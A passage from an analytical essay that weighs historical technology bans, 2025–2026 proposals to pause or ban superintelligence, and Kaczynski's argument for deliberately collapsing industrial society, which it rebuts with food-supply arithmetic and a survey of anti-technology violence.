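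More says that people failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Under a 1968 treaty, most countries promised not to build them and accepted inspections, in return for help with nuclear power. Inspectors could look for the large plants needed to make bomb material. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so a determined government can still build one.

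The 1968 treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but let five countries keep theirs. In 1946 the United States had tried to prevent the arms race altogether by proposing the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. People who think a single superintelligence could end human control need an agreement with no exceptions, which makes the Baruch Plan a closer model than the 1968 treaty.

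Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, so Joy could have known when he wrote his essay that the treaty had not stopped one of the most important countries from building these weapons.

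The United States continued to forgo biological weapons anyway, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and gained little from weapons that poorer enemies could copy. Giving up biological weapons was therefore not the unilateral disarmament that More feared. A government that gave up its best AI, however, would have no obvious substitute.

Bans on human reproductive cloning have been a clearer success. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and many countries soon banned cloning people. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Most people lose very little from the bans because they can have children in other ways. Cloning is also inefficient. The Shanghai team implanted 79 embryos in 21 females to get two healthy monkeys. Few people want to have a child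 by cloning, and a doctor who tried it with women would risk prison and the end of their career.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui took a similar risk with gene editing. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. McKibben lists "designer babies" among the inventions that people have reined in, and this remains broadly true. But while a ban on human gene editing can survive one violation, the first violation might be irreversible if the banned technology could kill everyone.

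Japan's abandonment of guns is the most disputed case. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy calls it the only example of "un-invention" he knows, though with many caveats. The claim that Japan gave up guns comes mainly from Noel Perrin, a professor of English, who argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the country had voluntarily returned to swords. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the late sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then restricted gun manufacture, and the country fought few battles for more than two centuries.

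Historians have since found that the shoguns did not eliminate guns. David Howell showed in 2009 that farmers kept many of them to hunt and to protect their crops. This weakens both McKibben's account and Bailey's complaint that the rulers kept guns from the peasants. Japan could neglect military technology because one government had defeated its domestic rivals and no foreign power was threatening to invade. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese quickly began buying and making modern weapons.

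Some bans have worked. They have lasted longest when, as with the treaty on the ozone layer, people gave up little and rivals could not gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Inspections helped enforce limits on nuclear weapons, and the lack of them helped the Soviet Union cheat on the ban on biological weapons. Superhuman AI meets few of these conditions because it could bring enormous profits and military power. Inspectors' main advantage would be its dependence on large data centres and specialised chips.

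### Banning or delaying superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. According to the Future of Life Institute, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon signed. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own poll, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

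Most supporters of these proposals want safety and do not oppose technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The Statement would allow superintelligence to be developed if scientists became confident that it was safe and the public supported it. Zerzan and Kingsnorth would still object, and McKibben's argument from sufficiency would still apply.

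Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban would cover systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

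Such a ban is fine-grained compared with Joy's proposal, because it would leave most AI legal. It is much broader than the rules Kurzweil proposed and goes further than moratoria on data centres, which restrict buildings rather than what the machines can do. Regulators would have to decide when a system exceeds human ability, which is difficult because AI already surpasses people at some tasks and fails at others. The second part of the definition addresses the danger more directly, but a developer might not discover that a system could disempower humanity until after training it.

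Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have taken a more limited approach. In June 2026 the company suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei then called for a slowdown in a September essay and announced a training delay in a second essay on 30 November.

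Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In pretraining, a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

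The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The reason is that Anthropic did not stop its other research. The forecasters expected more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company uses each new model to help develop the next. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90. These are the group's median estimates if the waiting period applied throughout the acceleration:

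| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found similar delays for superintelligence, but it used the same group's model, so it is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. The figures are uncertain because nobody has observed such an acceleration, but they suggest that a rule achieves little if it postpones one step and lets the rest of the work continue.

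Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits will be great. Kurzweil gave much the same reasons in 2000. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

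Lifland and colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. They think making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is far too short to allow this without an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

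The 1987 missile treaty that Anthropic mentioned offers some encouragement to supporters of such proposals. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Inspectors could count AI chips as they counted missiles, but they would also have to find out what the chips were computing without learning the other side's secrets.

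## Whether the collapse of industrial society would be the lesser harm

Every ban on a technology needs people to keep enforcing it, and Kaczynski thinks nobody can do that for long. He wants to end the technological system altogether, although he expects its collapse to kill many people.

### Kaczynski's inference

Kaczynski, in *Forward to Technological Slavery*, writes: "A lesser disaster now will avert a greater one later." To get there he needs five premises, some about facts and some about values:

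1. Nobody can reform, restrain or guide the technological system. (Empirical)
2. If the system keeps developing, it will end in physical catastrophe or reduce people to "a degraded and servile condition". (Empirical, although calling the second outcome a disaster is a moral judgement)
3. The longer the system grows, the worse its eventual collapse will be. (Empirical)
4. A collapse now would be less bad than what will otherwise happen. (Both, because it means weighing deaths against lost freedom)
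5. People may deliberately cause a lesser disaster to avert a greater one. (Moral)

He concludes that people who want to defend themselves against technology need a revolution to bring the system down.

Kaczynski names Bill Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner as respectable people who share his fears. He says he knows of no conventionally published writer who has openly accepted that collapse is the only way out, and he blames timidity. More likely, such writers reject his first premise. Joy, for example, hoped that inspections would work. The American environmental writer Derrick Jensen came close to Kaczynski's conclusion in *Endgame* (2006), where he argued that the longer people wait for civilisation to crash, the worse the crash will be.

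The first premise depends on Kaczynski's theory of competition and on his claim that nobody can separate the good parts of technology from the bad. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is evidence against both. Even someone who accepted the first two premises would have to ask how many people a collapse would kill.

### How many people could live without industry

Kaczynski admits in his manifesto that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology, but he gives no figure. Archaeologists usually estimate that one million to ten million people were alive when farming began, about 12,000 years ago. By 1800, when nearly all farmers still relied on muscle, manure and wood, the population was about a billion.

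Pre-industrial methods could support more people than were alive in 1800, because people now farm roughly four times as much land. If all of it yielded as much as farmland did in 1800, it would feed about four billion people. That estimate is generous, because much of the newer farmland is poor or needs pumped water. Separately, Jan Willem Erisman and his colleagues calculated in 2008 that fertiliser made from industrial ammonia fed 48% of the world's population. Without it, today's farms could feed about 4.3 billion people, even with tractors.

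| Way of getting food | People fed | Share of today's 8.3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | up to 10 million | 0.1% |
| Farming as in 1800 | 1 billion | 12% |
| Methods of 1800 on all of today's farmland | 4 billion | 48% |
| Today's farming without synthetic fertiliser | 4.3 billion | 52% |

Zerzan wants people to live by foraging. Kaczynski would allow water wheels and blacksmiths, so the second and third rows fit his proposal better. Even those rows apply only if farmers have the necessary skills, seed and draft animals, which few now have. A large city would run out of food long before its inhabitants could learn to plough.

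These numbers also weaken Kaczynski's claim that delay makes the disaster worse. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline. If a collapse would leave a billion people alive whenever it came, it would kill 7.3 billion now and 9.3 billion at the peak. Causing the collapse now would therefore reduce expected deaths only if the chance of the later one was above 78%. Most of today's adults would also have lived out their lives by then.

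Kaczynski's case is stronger if the alternative to collapse is extinction. The threshold then falls to 71%, and it falls much further for anyone who counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. But to protect those generations, the collapse would have to be permanent, which Kaczynski admits nobody can guarantee. It would also have to leave survivors. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, he wants revolutionaries to be undeterred even by nuclear war.

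### What the primitivists answer

Zerzan wants the change to be voluntary. He told Gizmodo that he would like to see mass society "radically decentralized into face-to-face communities". When the interviewer asked how he could persuade people to give up vaccines and anaesthesia, he answered that reality would either convince them or not. He also said that a few people cannot achieve such a future in isolation. Communities of volunteers like the Amish would therefore not be enough, and he has to hope that nearly everyone will come to agree with him.

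In a short postscript to *Future Primitive*, Zerzan suggested permaculture (growing food in ways that imitate natural ecosystems) and city gardens as steps away from civilisation. The British primitivist John Moore wrote that the movement draws inspiration from primitive life but does not aim to copy it. Mass starvation is less likely under either approach, but Moore's leaves it unclear which technologies people would keep.

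A peaceful transition would take a long time. If women everywhere had one child on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. With 30-year generations, the population would take roughly 90 years to fall to a billion and almost 300 to fall to ten million. People would have to keep making fertiliser and medicine for most of that time, and whoever still had factories and power stations could also build AI. Gradual primitivism might be humane, but it could not prevent a singularity in this century unless people also banned AI research.

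Other primitivists say they don't want billions of people to die but that nobody can prevent it. Gillis, in *A Quick and Dirty Critique of Primitivist & Anti-Civ Thought*, answers that if seven billion lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of saving civilisation should occupy people's every waking moment. He adds that when he suggests possible remedies, such as safer nuclear reactors, many primitivists angrily say they would blow them up. Gillis opposes primitivism and doesn't say how many people he asked, but his reasoning is sound. Anyone who regrets the coming deaths has every reason to help prevent them, and sabotaging a remedy would mean choosing to let those people die.

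### Moen's criticism

The Norwegian philosopher Ole Martin Moen grants Kaczynski more than most critics do. He agrees that nobody can steer technology reliably, because nobody can predict its effects. No one foresaw that the printing press would help start the Reformation. He also accepts that rivals have reasons to adopt new technologies before anyone can regulate them. He points out that defenders of human enhancement share some of these worries. Nick Bostrom fears an arms race in AI, and Julian Savulescu argues that people evolved to live in small groups with simple weapons and are morally unprepared for the powers they now have.

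Bostrom and Savulescu recommend research into the risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation. Savulescu would add more surveillance and, if possible, biological changes to make people less aggressive and more cooperative. Moen finds such proposals far more promising than Kaczynski's, though he admits it is hard to tell whether they would work.

Moen objects that Kaczynski sees only two possible futures for a technological society, extinction or a life like that in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where people are contented but unfree. Kaczynski also insists that no society can predict its own development for long, so he has little basis for being so sure. Moen goes too far when he says Kaczynski gives no arguments for the prediction, because the theory of self-propagating systems is an argument that extinction will follow, though it is not strong enough to exclude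 every other future.

Moen also doubts that the revolution could achieve its aim. Revolutionaries would need to shut down industry in every country at about the same time, since by Kaczynski's reasoning any country that kept it would gain an advantage. To stop industry returning, they would presumably have to burn the libraries and imprison or kill the scientists. Kaczynski wants them to use modern technology to win, then give up the technology and the power it brings. Given his cynicism about organisations, it is strange that he expects this one to disband.

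Moen thinks Kaczynski can overlook these problems because he assumes that almost nothing in a technological future is worth having. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *T* be the average value of a life in the technological future, *P* the average value of a life after the collapse, and *s* the share of people who survive. Counting only people now alive, collapse is better when

s × P > T

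If 12% of people survive, collapse is the lesser harm only if a survivor's life is worth more than eight times as much as a life in the technological future. If the survivors are foragers, it has to be worth more than 800 times as much. But if a life in the technological future has no value or negative value, any number of survivors is enough. Moen compares this outlook to that of a prisoner in a concentration camp, for whom an escape is worth trying even if it will probably fail, because everything good is outside.

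Kaczynski could defend a very low value for *T*. He writes in the manifesto that many people care more about freedom and dignity than about a long life, and that it may be better to die fighting than to live without purpose. People sometimes make that choice for themselves, and others admire them for it, but Kaczynski would be making it for billions of strangers, including children. Most of these strangers show no sign of finding their lives worthless. Even someone who shared his values would need a further argument for imposing them on everyone else.

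### Whether collapse would bring freedom

Gillis doubts that the survivors of a collapse would be free. He argues that steel would remain in the ruins and that the result would be "a permanent unending version of the middle ages". When some empires fell, others would probably replace them. Some industry might also survive, for example in Brazil, which he says runs almost entirely on hydroelectric power. He exaggerates, since dams supplied less than two thirds of Brazil's electricity when he wrote and its lorries ran on diesel. But a government that kept even a few power stations and arms factories would have a great advantage over neighbours who had none.

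History supports Gillis, since the closest example of a billion people living mostly without industry is the world of 1800. The historian Adam Hochschild has written that well over three quarters of all people then lived in some form of slavery or serfdom. Kaczynski could reply that small bands beyond the reach of such states would be free. Some would, but Gillis sees little appeal in a few people hiding between "various Roman Empires". Foraging could support at most ten million people, so most survivors would have to farm, and armed rulers could seize their harvests.

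In *15 Post-Primitivist Theses*, Gillis adds that physical scarcity itself encourages people to oppress one another. This is plausible in a famine, when those who control the grain have power over everyone else. It is less true of egalitarian foragers such as the !Kung.

Collapse might not save wild nature either. Hungry people would hunt and clear land wherever they could. Gillis notes that somebody has to look after nuclear plants and stores of toxic chemicals, and that forests cannot absorb all the carbon people have released from fossil fuels. He wants engineers to remove it and put it back underground. A defender of collapse could accept all this and still argue that the climate would be worse if industry continued, because ending industry would stop most new emissions.

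### Who has acted on these ideas

Few people have tried to bring industry down, and they do not all get their ideas from primitivism. In "The Unabomber and the origins of anti-tech radicalism" (2021), the political theorist Sean Fleming used Kaczynski's papers at the University of Michigan to trace the manifesto mainly to three academics. Ellul supplied the idea of a technological system that nobody controls. The zoologist Desmond Morris had compared people in cities to animals in a zoo. The psychologist Martin Seligman had shown that animals given inescapable shocks often stop trying to escape later, even when they could. The power process owes much to Seligman, because it attributes modern despair to having no control. In his foreword, Kaczynski credits Ellul but mentions neither Morris nor Seligman.

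Fleming's account helps explain why Kaczynski fits badly among environmentalists, although *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) points out that researchers have often classified him as one. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, finds hostility to technology in three extremist movements. In *Understanding Anti-Technology Extremism* (2026), the Program on Extremism's summary of a panel discussion, he says insurrectionary anarchists fear a "prison society" run by elites. Eco-extremists want revenge for wild nature and have given up on revolution, while eco-fascists long for a lost union of nation and nature. Kaczynski has influenced all three movements, but anarchists and fascists want very different societies after the collapse.

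The French group Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in 2022, takes much of its theory from Kaczynski but works in public. It runs workshops and debates, and in November 2024 it blockaded a cybersecurity conference in Rennes to protest military and civilian uses of AI. In February 2025 it held a meeting to oppose the Paris AI summit and disrupted another critics' meeting that it considered too moderate. The Lowy Institute's *When technology becomes target political violence* reports that the group now calls itself Anti-Tech Revolution and describes its methods as legal and non-violent, although a blockade can break the law. Some left-wing groups in France call it reactionary.

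The group uses peaceful methods, but it hopes for a cascading failure of industrial technology, which would kill billions of people if the estimates of food supply are even roughly right. Even if its members condemn every bombing, they should still explain to the public how those people would eat.

In Mexico, the group Individualists Tending Towards the Wild attacked nanotechnology researchers in 2011. Gizmodo writes that the group's bombs killed two people, while Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, mentions the killing of one nanotechnology scientist. *Nature* reported in 2012 that the best-known attack, at a university near Mexico City in August 2011, injured two professors, who both survived. The group later claimed responsibility for the fatal 2011 shooting of a biotechnology researcher. Lubrano counts 48 attacks claimed by the group across several countries and says its activity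 has declined.

He also describes a series of incidents in 2026:

| Date | Place | Incident | Reported motive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Berlin | Sabotage that cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Anarchist opposition to fossil fuels and AI's electricity use |
| 3 April | Rome | Arrest of a man accused of planning attacks | Anarcho-primitivism and admiration for Kaczynski |
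| 6 April | Indianapolis | Shooting at a city councillor's home | Dispute over a planned data centre |
| 7 April | Pisa | Arson at the building site of a research centre | Anarchist opposition to military research |
| 10 April | San Francisco | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home | Fear that AI threatens humanity |

Only the man in Rome is reported to have been a primitivist, and he has been accused of planning an attack, not of carrying one out. The man accused of attacking Altman's home seems to have feared that AI would cause human extinction, as do many people who like modern technology. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that he had been active on the Discord server of Pause AI, a campaign group. Pause AI and a separate group, Stop AI, both condemned the violence and said he had never been a member.

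Lubrano thinks these attacks are part of a long, quiet escalation. He may be right, but he also says that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks and that existing databases often misclassify such attacks. Without a comprehensive database, it is hard to tell whether attacks have increased or have only received more attention.

### Inevitability and desperation

In July 2026 researchers warned that technologists might be making violence more likely. They were concerned that people may become desperate if they keep hearing that AI will disrupt their lives and that nothing can stop it (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). On a panel that month, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada said that when an AI system harms someone, it is often unclear who is responsible, so people direct their anger at visible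 targets such as executives. He also said that companies introduce AI faster than people can adapt to it.

The warning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) quotes a study that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This association does not show that fear causes the support, because people who distrust institutions may be more inclined to both, and very few people who tell researchers they support violence ever commit any.

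If talk of inevitability does cause desperation, Kaczynski is as much to blame as Altman. He tells his readers that reform can never work, which leaves them with revolution or despair. Non-violent campaigners say that reform can work. Waging Nonviolence (2026) gives angry readers a reason to organise by arguing that inevitability is a bluff by companies that have bet enormous sums on AI before becoming profitable, and that even slowing them down could make those bets fail.

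In *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence*, George Washington University researcher Jordyn Abrams calls for public discussion of AI to rest on facts instead of fear, quoting Dario Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" approach. That is good advice, but it cannot mean playing down a danger for which there is evidence. A scientist who believes AI might cause extinction should say so, and can add that people still have peaceful ways to prevent it.

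Governments can make that believable by letting people influence decisions. Veilleux-Lepage argues that regulation keeps grievances inside political institutions, and thinks New York's moratorium on data centres may help. The Lowy Institute compares today's critics with the Luddites, some of whom began breaking machines only after their requests for negotiations and legal protection had repeatedly failed.

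### Why the violence does not refute the objections

An argument is no less sound because a murderer believes it. Moen makes this point about Kaczynski. Gillis, who thinks primitivism is wrong, says that neither extremism nor radicalism is a reason to reject an idea. Kaczynski's crimes, for example, are not evidence for or against the claim that people lose control by depending on machines.

The violence matters more to the argument for collapse, because advocating collapse includes advocating mass death. If apparently reasonable premises imply that it is permissible to starve billions of people, that is a strong reason to suspect that a premise is false, and several of the premises here could be. This objection does not affect McKibben's case for having enough, Næss's case for wild nature or Illich's case against radical monopolies, since none of them advocates collapse.

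Most objectors reject violence for their own reasons. Many want to keep hospitals and farms running and object only to particular technologies. Næss wrote about Gandhi's ethics of non-violence, and in 1970 police carried him away from a peaceful protest against a dam at the Mardøla waterfall in Norway. Even Zerzan condemned Kaczynski's bombings. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on human-level AI, but UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes the group's website as saying that "Non-violent resistance is the only answer".

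Some evidence suggests that they are right about tactics too. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Those campaigns were trying to remove governments or win territory, so the figures may not apply to a campaign against AI. But one of the reasons Chenoweth and Stephan gave probably applies, which is that more people are willing to join a peaceful movement. Persuading several governments to give up a profitable technology will take a great many people.
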